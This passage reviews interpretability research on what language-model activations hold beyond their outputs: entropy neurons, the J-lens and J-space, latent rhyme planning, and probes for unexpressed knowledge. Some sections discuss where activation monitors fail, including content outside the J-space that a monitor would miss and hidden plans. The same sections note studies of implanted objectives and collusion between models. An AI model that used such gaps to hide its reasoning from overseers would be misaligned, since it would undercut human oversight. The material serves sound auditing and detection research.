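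Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons in the final MLP that write almost entirely to these directions. These neurons have unusually large output weights even though training usually penalizes large weights, so they probably serve some function. Following earlier work, the paper calls them entropy neurons because they control the entropy of the model's prediction, which is how widely it spreads probability over tokens.

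The neurons work through normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the activation by a measure of its overall size. In the version called RMS normalisation, leaving out some learned scaling factors, this is

normalised x = x / √(mean of the squares of x's numbers)

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The model divides both by their root mean square, and the unembedding then uses only the first as a token's score. For (3, 0), the mean square is 4.5, so the score is 3/√4.5 = 1.41. For (3, 4), the mean square is 12.5, so the score is 3/√12.5 = 0.85. The second number is in the null space of the unembedding, but changing it from 0 to 4 lowers the score by 40 percent. If the only other token has a score of 0, this token's probability falls from 80 to 70 percent.

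To check that entropy neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token. They measured the total effect with normalisation free to respond, and the direct effect with its scale frozen. The two effects were nearly the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. They also found entropy neurons in models from several other families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

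These neurons respond to what is in the text. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident about what comes next. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and, during the second copy, kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Lower confidence slightly increases the loss when the model is right but greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation almost back to its level in the first copy. Information about the text therefore passes through the effective null space and affects the output.

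At the last layer, however, this route is very limited. The model could store an elaborate pattern in those directions, but normalisation depends only on how much the pattern adds to the activation's size, and it divides everything by the same amount. The pattern can therefore make the model more or less confident but can hardly favour one particular token. Sampled text may still change, because flatter probabilities make unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled. Earlier in the model, this restriction does not apply, because later layers can still read those directions.

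*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied the same subspace with a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Only about 0.4 percent of its latents aligned noticeably with the ten directions to which the unembedding gives the least weight. Three quarters of these null-space latents were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which is unusually often for sparse autoencoder latents. Removing some of them changed output entropy far more than removing randomly chosen latents. For the two latents most strongly linked to entropy, freezing the normalisation scale made this change much smaller, as it did for the entropy neurons.

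Other null-space latents had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these may carry other internal signals, perhaps related to attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one in a text, that many later positions attend to. The researchers did not establish what the latents do. In the perturbation studies, these latents come closest to stored information without a known use, but they could still affect other outputs or have effects in other contexts.

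### Massive activations and partial blindness

The weights of earlier layers can also show which parts of the residual stream those layers use. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, studied massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that become orders of magnitude larger than the rest and stay large through nearly the whole network. In a 2.56-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest reached 3,920. Any later layer could in principle subtract these numbers, but according to the paper, later layers barely read them and so continue to add to them without correcting them.

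They scored how far each matrix ignores a given number in the activation:

score = 1/(1 + r)

Here r is the matrix's squared weight on that number, divided by its average squared weight on all the numbers. The score is 0.5 if the matrix gives the number average weight and 1 if it gives the number no weight. Across four models, the typical massive activation scored between 0.70 and 0.78 in the attention blocks' value matrices, which determine the content that attention copies. It scored between 0.59 and 0.66 in the MLPs' input matrices, and close to 0.5 in the matrices that write to the stream.

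The contrast between reading and writing is clear, but "blindness" is too strong a word for the reading side. Solving for r shows that, even in the layer that weights each number least, the value matrices give these numbers 28 to 43 percent of the average squared weight, and the MLPs give them roughly 50 to 70 percent. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues themselves describe a leak in the MLPs, where some neurons still respond.

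They also trained versions of a 1.28-billion-parameter model in which the value matrices had to read every direction equally. Massive activations still appeared, and the other matrices that read from the residual stream still ignored them. Applying the constraint to the MLPs' input matrices instead cut the largest activation from 2,270 to 681 but did not eliminate the phenomenon. The asymmetry evidently doesn't depend on a single component.

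This evidence is about access through the weights and doesn't measure variance or any effect on the output. A number that a matrix gives little weight can still affect what the matrix reads, because these models normalise the stream before each attention block and each MLP. One enormous number therefore shrinks all the others, just as the 4 reduced the reading of the 3.

### Concepts in quiet directions

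*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports that concepts concentrate in "low-variance" directions. Variance here measures how strongly the rows of the unembedding matrix extend along a direction. Apart from some adjustments, it is the square of the singular value divided by the number of tokens. A low-variance direction therefore has a small direct effect, but activations may still vary a great deal along it.

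They found a direction in the final layer of each of 17 models for 27 concepts, such as verb endings, male and female, and countries and their capitals. They then ordered the unembedding matrix's directions from highest to lowest variance and added up the share of each concept that lay along them. On average, the directions needed to cover half of a concept accounted for 93 percent of the matrix's variance, compared with 76 percent for a random direction. Concepts therefore tend to lie more along low-variance directions than random directions do, although two small Llama models and OLMoE-1B-7B showed no such tendency by this measure.

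To measure a total effect, they split each concept's direction into a loud part, along the tenth of directions with the highest variance, and a quiet part, along the tenth with the lowest. They added one part or the other at four layers in the second half of the model and recorded perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In Gemma-2-2B, at one strength, the loud part raised perplexity by 4.8 percent and the quiet part by 1.8 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 383 and 223 percent. The pattern did not hold in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B, where the quiet part sometimes raised perplexity more than the loud part. The researchers chose which strengths to highlight after seeing all the results, so the exact ratios are weak evidence.

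In Llama, pushing activations along the directions that least affect the unembedding's output still more than tripled the model's perplexity. Directions with a small direct effect at the end of a model can have a large total effect from the middle layers, and they can also carry recognisable concepts.

None of these studies found a hidden plan in directions with little effect, but none looked for one. Acharya and colleagues list planning among the abstract concepts they did not test. The uses researchers have identified for information in these directions are more mundane. For example, GPT-2 uses one such signal to lower its confidence when a passage repeats.

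## Intervention studies: unspoken knowledge and plans in ordinary models

The perturbation studies began with directions that have little effect and asked what those directions carry. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, instead began by looking for information that Claude could put into words if asked. They then tested what that information did when nobody asked. It made up only a small part of each activation and often did not appear in the output, but changing it changed the model's answers and, in one example, the planned ending of a line of verse.

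### How the J-lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words. It uses a Jacobian, which measures how a small change in that activation changes the last layer's activation, rather than the token scores, at the same position and later ones.

For each prompt, the researchers take the activation at layer ℓ and position t and compute the derivatives of the final activation at position t′ with respect to it. They average the resulting matrices over every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts:

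J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

This gives one square matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates what the activation tends to contribute to the final layer, now and later. The model's own normalisation and its unembedding matrix W then convert the estimate into a probability for each token:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

The averaging is essential because it keeps a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word and removes most of the effects specific to any one prompt. For example, in a question about how many legs an animal has, a push along the direction for "spider" might raise the score for "8". In most other text, there is no reason to expect the same push to favour "8", but it may still make the word "spider" more likely.

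An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, as if every layer used the same coordinates. It agrees with the J-lens near the end of a model but produces mostly noise in earlier layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) independently compared the two methods on Minerva-7B. In the layers from 61 to 94 percent of the way through the model, the J-lens found suppressed answers on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The J-lens was also slightly ahead at every other depth.

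A low J-lens score doesn't prove that a direction is harmless. The J-lens averages across contexts, so it would give a low score to a direction that raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half. It also uses derivatives, so it could miss a direction like b in the earlier example, which has no effect until it passes a threshold.

### The J-space and the swap

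Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a row of the matrix W J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these vectors can usually reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, typically no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space is the set of activations that such a combination can produce exactly. It isn't a subspace, because the sum of two activations from the J-space may need 50 vectors and so fall outside it.

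Activations don't lie exactly in the J-space, so an algorithm splits each one into two parts. It searches for the few J-lens vectors whose weighted sum comes closest to the activation. That sum is the J-space part, and whatever is left over is the remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations.

To test what a concept does, the researchers swap it for another. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the J-lens vector for "spider" and 1 unit of the vector for "ant". The swap subtracts 4 units of the "spider" vector and adds 4 of the "ant" vector, so the activation then contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same, and the model continues its computation from the altered activation.

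### Small components with large effects

The first experiments examined what a model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the model's activations at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers acknowledge that some link between the lens and the model's reports is built into the method, because the lens is made from effects on words. They therefore needed a representation of each concept that did not come from the lens. To get one, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space part and the remainder, rescaled both to the same length, and repeated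 the swap with each.

A second experiment tested reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to infer "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations changed its top answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such two-hop questions, the researchers built a probe for the unspoken middle step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same concept with different clues. They split the probe in the same way as before and swapped each part.

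| | Naming a chosen item | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | New item among the five likeliest words | New answer ranked first |
| J-space part's share of the variance | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping plain J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

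The share of variance measures how much of the concept's vector lies in the J-space, and the success rate measures the effect of changing that part. In both experiments, the remainder of the vector was much larger, but changing it altered far fewer answers.

The first experiment rescaled the two parts of the vector to equal length. The J-space part has 6 or 7 percent of the vector's variance, which makes it about a quarter of the vector's length, so the rescaling stretched it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The gap between 59 and 5 percent therefore compares the two kinds of direction at equal strength. It doesn't show that the J-space part would change as many reports at its natural size.

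The last row of the table addresses a different objection, that later layers might recognise a concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. To test this, the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-space values at their original levels throughout the model. The swap then had almost no effect, so most of the remainder's influence on these answers had passed through the J-space.

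The model's wiring helps explain how a small component can matter so much. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues tested these heads by telling the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, while adding the vector for a word such as "lightning" as the model read the message. The model often named the implanted word when it reported what it had detected, without having used the word earlier in its reply.

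They then switched off the 1 percent of middle-layer heads that copied J-space content best, and the rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 percent. But these heads would have looked nearly irrelevant in a test on ordinary text alone, where switching them off changed the model's top choice of next token at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for randomly chosen heads.

### Do the swaps really change a middle step?

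In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against a simpler explanation of the two-hop results, in which the vector for "France" already contains some of "Paris", so that swapping the country also swaps in part of the answer. If that fully explained the results, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

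An arithmetic example provides stronger evidence. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model has to pass through 21 and 42 on the way to 49. Replacing 42 with 63 pushed the answer towards 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 pushed it towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the swap merely introduced a number that resembled the answer, inserting 63 should have had the same effect at both steps.

Swaps don't always work, though. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, using several questions about each, and only 76 put the expected answer first. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, but none of the number-word swaps succeeded. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the J-lens vectors don't match.

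The best independent check is Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated many of the experiments with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They found a weak positive effect on verbal reports and reproduced the results on questions in other languages and on misspelt words. In two-hop questions, however, swapping in the answer directly always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose vectors are closely related. They could not replicate the arithmetic result, which Nanda attributes to possible experimenter error or to the weaker model.

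Nanda still finds the original evidence convincing. He concludes that models have some internal working memory for middle steps, and that the J-space approximates it. The evidence is strongest for the Claude models. The Qwen results support the general idea, but not the claim that swapping a middle step works the same way everywhere.

### Plans for words not yet written

A middle step is unspoken knowledge, but a plan also has to concern something the model will do later. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the first. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation. A model that improvises looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line, whereas a model that plans internally represents the rhyme word at an earlier position, and that representation influences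 the words leading up to it.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's next line ended in "rabbit". When researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. So the features affected the rhyme, but a change in the last word alone doesn't show that they also shaped the words before it.

Gurnee and colleagues also found an example of planning in Sonnet 4.5. Given "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" before the model began writing the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word had affected the choice of the word before it.

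This evidence comes from a single couplet, and Nanda's team could not reproduce the poetry results on Qwen. Other studies suggest that model size matters. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, steered models towards a different rhyme and measured how soon the new text departed from the original. Steering changed the words before the rhyme more than ordinary random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

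*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for plans in small open models at the line break between two rhyming lines. It found none, and intervening there had no effect on the rhyme in 444 pairs and 8,640 composed lines. The paper leaves three explanations open: planning may need a larger model, the plan may take a form that the paper's tools can't detect, or these models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it.

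In text generally, researchers can often predict a word several positions ahead from a model's current activation, and there are two competing explanations. One is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something now because it will help predict later tokens. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful for later ones.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) tested whether models compute features specifically for later tokens ("pre-caching") or whether the features they compute for the next token also happen to help later ("breadcrumbs"). It used "myopic" training, which gives a model no credit for computations that help only at later positions. The results suggested that GPT-2 relies on breadcrumbs, although pre-caching became more important in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless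 Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features serving the next token did. Being able to read a future word from an activation is therefore weak evidence of a plan.

Interventions are stronger evidence if they happen early enough. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) replaces the activation at a given position and layer with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme. It counts that location as a "causally active planning site" only if the replacement substantially redirects the output towards the different rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) also tests the words before the rhyme. Researchers remove the first line and the final word, then check whether the rest of the second line still leads the model to the intended rhyme. If it does, the model may have written those words to lead up to the rhyme.

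How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on two artificial tasks. When the models generated strings from a grammar, their internal computations mostly carried information about the next few tokens. When they had to find a path through a network, those computations also carried considerable information about more distant tokens. Together, these studies show that short-range plans can exist in activations before any of the planned words appear, but none of them found a goal that persists across a conversation.

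### Concepts held while writing something else

In the rhyming example, the plan soon affected the output, but a model can also hold a concept internally while writing unrelated text. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first in several layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In both cases, the last few layers switched to the next piece of "crookedly", and neither the fruit nor the arithmetic appeared in the output.

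These experiments only read activations, so they don't show that the information had any effect. Much of the apparent concentration on a topic may also be a response to the word itself rather than to the instruction. A concept almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't mention it, but mentioning it without any instruction to think about it brought it into the lens almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it.

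The arithmetic example is less open to this objection when the prompt contains the sum but not its result. Another test suggests that instructions can change the J-space with little effect on the rest of the model's representation. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a piece of JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely moved. Actual Python code moved that probe strongly.

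The J-space can't hold much at one position. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active above chance, but many describe the same thing. When the model read lists of unrelated words, about six were present at a time across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues suggest in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the contents may be best understood as a single state of mind or context. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many brain systems can use it.

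Models also have more difficulty holding two things at once when one of them requires calculation. Two held concepts appeared together at the same token about as often as chance would predict, but a held concept and the result of a sum rarely did. Where one was present, the other was also present only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in a control. This limits how much of a plan could be active at one position, but not the plan as a whole, because attention can retrieve information from every earlier position.

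### Effects from outside the J-space

Since the J-space part of an activation is so influential, it would be easy to assume that the remainder does little. Line lengths show otherwise. When a text has lines of roughly equal width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written in order to break the next line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and three different tasks:

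- When the model simply continued the text, it broke the lines at about the right width, but numbers were almost entirely absent from the J-lens. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties left the line break where it was.
- When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens. In one passage the model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65.
- When they asked for the first letter of the number, even more positions contained numbers. The swap changed the answer from F to S, the first letter of any number in the sixties.

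The character count affected the output in all three tasks, but it entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or use it in a further step. A monitor that read the J-lens during the first task would have missed the count, even though it was controlling where the lines ended.

A concept can also appear in the J-lens without affecting how the model does a task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all three cases. When they swapped it for "French", the model answered that the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must have done so using information about the language that the swap didn't change.

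Removing a concept from the same layers can affect a model's answers to one question but not another. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre for France. They then removed the concept's J-lens vector from the earlier part of the middle layers. The model could still name the country when asked. But when they asked for a country that the sentence did not describe, it wrongly named the implied one about five times as often as it had before the removal. Someone who tested only the first question would have concluded that the model didn't use this information.

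To see what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the test would affect internal reasoning more than the choice of output. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero when the directions were removed across the widest range of layers. Its scores on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets also fell, to below those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact.

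This intervention was strong but didn't remove the whole J-space, since about 25 vectors are usually active and the researchers removed at most ten. It is also unclear where the boundary lies between affected and unaffected tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts as something that doesn't involve the J-space. But performance fell sharply on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

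They describe the tasks that survive as "automatic", meaning well practised. The arithmetic example suggests that a single calculation can combine both kinds of processing. Swapping 21 or 42 changed the answer, but swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. On a set of school mathematics problems, removing J-space content did much less damage when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that the written steps replaced some of what the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

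The same division matters for hidden behaviour. A plan that the model has to assemble from several facts would probably pass through the J-space, where the J-lens might find it. A harmful habit that training has reinforced many times might not pass through the J-space, just as the character count did not. Gurnee and colleagues make this point and say that monitoring the J-space isn't enough to guarantee a model is safe.

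### What the J-lens can miss or misread

The most obvious limitation of the J-lens is its vocabulary. It has one vector for each token, but many concepts need several tokens. "Blackmail", for example, appears only as "black", which a reader would have to recognise as the start of a longer word. On two-hop questions, both reading and swapping the middle step became much less reliable as the number of tokens in it grew.

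The researchers tried to solve this with a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a given word or phrase, and averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. The average, corrected for the general statistics of activations, served as a vector for the whole phrase. This worked about equally well for phrases of one to four tokens, but someone has to choose the phrases in advance. It also sometimes showed the final answer too early, in layers where the model was still working on an intermediate step. Neither version shows how concepts are related. A reader couldn't tell from "spider", "legs" and "eight" which animal has how many legs, or from "deceive" and "user" who intends to deceive whom.

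Some of Qwen's Chinese tokens are whole phrases, which provided an accidental test of what a richer vocabulary might reveal. Nanda's team found tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" in the J-lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering activations away from these tokens' directions made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The result is preliminary, and strong steering can damage a model in unrelated ways. But the result suggests that activations may contain signs of what a model is about to work out, as well as the facts it is using, and that a lens limited to short English words would miss those signs.

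False positives are harder to measure. Some words in the lens make no sense to researchers, who can't tell whether they are noise or unrecognised concepts. Others make sense but may be unrelated to what the model is doing, as "Spanish" was when the model continued the passage. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses, which other methods should then test. This is a serious limitation when looking for hidden plans, because a word such as "secretly" might reflect an intention, a topic in the prompt or an error in the lens. Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the lens to examine models with deliberately implanted objectives, to audit Claude and, in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), to study collusion between models.

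The lens also works only over part of a model's depth, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through in Sonnet 4.5. After that range, it mostly shows the next token. Before it, the readings are largely noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. One experiment without the lens suggests that the earlier boundary is partly real. When they gave the model mathematical mixtures of two countries' names, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture in early layers, but settled near one country or the other from about layer 38 onwards.

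Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical reason to distrust the early layers. Let f(h) be the average final activation that follows from a middle-layer activation h. If the activations have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a result called Stein's identity gives

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov is the covariance. The right-hand side is the matrix that ordinary linear regression would use to predict f(h) from h. In this ideal case, the J-lens is therefore the best possible linear prediction of what the model will go on to represent in its final layer. Two kinds of error make it worse in practice: f is not linear, and real activations are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors were larger in earlier layers, which have more of the network still ahead of them.

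The same result bears on why the J-lens works as well as it does. The tuned lens, a rival method, also fits a linear map for each layer, but trains it to match the model's next-token predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to skip the middle steps and show the answer. Nanda explains that a regression also picks up whatever usually occurs with a concept, whereas a derivative measures the effect of changing the concept itself. The J-lens's average derivative and the tuned lens's regression would be identical if activations were Gaussian and both methods predicted the same thing. Some of the J-lens's advantage may therefore come from the departures from this ideal case that Yan and colleagues count as error.

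Yan and colleagues also found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the total in the J-lens, which averages over all later positions. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a nearby one, and others involve a few positions with unusually wide influence. Building the lens from only the strongest 20 percent of pairs made it show the correct middle steps in about 18 percent more places on average, though not on two-hop questions.

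The lens therefore gives most weight to effects on nearby text and at a few special positions. The standard version uses 128-token passages, so the average excludes effects further ahead than that. The lens could still detect a longer-term plan if the model represented it with the same directions it uses for words it is about to output, but these experiments did not test whether models do that.

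## Elicitation studies: knowledge and skills that outputs do not show

The J-lens experiments traced information that a model used to reach an answer. Other studies look for knowledge or skills that a model's answers don't show. For example, a model may name the wrong manufacturer of a bus even though a probe can pick out the right one, or it may fail a test that it passes when the prompt includes a password. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out such knowledge or skills.

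These studies have different implications for monitoring depending on whether the knowledge was in the activations, where a probe could have found it, or only in the weights.

### Readable information may be unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can read information that is useless for a network's task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained a probe to tell past tense from present in new sentences. The probe was right up to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well on networks whose training data had included both tenses.

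Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When one network trained on the full data started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82 to 61 percent. A network can therefore keep information from earlier training even when its current task doesn't need it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used ablation to test whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They studied BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions the probe used from BERT's last activation, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random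 directions.

With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly. This figure is so high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
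| Type of named entity | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

Probes could easily read phrase boundaries from the activations, but removing that information did not harm the model's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The last row is much less informative, because Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, which would ruin almost any prediction.

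Even the result for phrase boundaries depends on the test. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may also have used this information in earlier layers. By the last layer, it was in low-sensitivity activations, but it looks more like a remnant of earlier processing than a concealed ability.

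### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more facts than they express. They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. They then gave every answer a score and measured how well the scores separated right from wrong:

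K = (pairs in which the correct answer outscores the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

They used three scores based on output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of responding "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on other questions. The probe read the model's activations after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer.

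One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent. The candidates were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the correct answer higher in three pairs. Ranking them by the probability of "True" did so in five, and ranking them with the probe did so in all eight.

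Across all questions, K was on average 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best output-based score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama-3-8B. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Chance can account for some of these cases. If a question had only six candidates, a random ranking would put the correct answer first a sixth of the time.

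Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples also raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the correct answer whenever it was missing from the samples, accuracy rose to 32 percent, so one obstacle was that the models rarely generated some correct answers that the probe could identify.

The probe could assess a candidate answer only after it was supplied, so these results don't show that "Volvo Buses" was in Gemma's activations while the model was writing "BMW". The link between the bus and its maker must have been in the weights, and supplying the answer brought it into the activations. The recognition signal then affected the model's "True" judgement less than it could have. This is awkward for monitoring, because an investigator has to guess the hidden fact before the activations can confirm it.

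### How much the output scores already contain

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output scores. They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it scored 50 percent. A probe trained on other logical structures nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

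This was mostly due to a badly placed threshold. The model answers "YES" when the score for that token exceeds the score for "NO". The margin between the two scores was positive for every conclusion but tended to be larger for valid ones. Ranking the conclusions by margin gave an AUROC of 0.887. Requiring a margin of about 2.9 instead of 0 raised accuracy to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples left the ranking of conclusions largely unchanged but shifted the margins so that about half fell below zero.

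The probe's advantage over the margin shrank in larger models.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one for a mundane reason: 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

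Some of the probe's success also had little to do with logic. When Villuri and colleagues left out the premises, a probe still identified valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because many invalid ones sounded implausible. On conclusions that only swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the probe did pick up some real reasoning, but less than a single overall AUROC would suggest.

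In this experiment, the knowledge was in the activations and affected the output by shifting the token scores, but not enough to change the top-ranked token. Anyone who could see the scores would have found most of the knowledge without examining the model's internals.

The threshold explanation doesn't directly apply to the factual questions in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their probe with output probabilities. They also ranked answers to the same question, and moving a threshold cannot change a ranking. Villuri and colleagues used artificial tasks and did not repeat the *Inside-Out* study.

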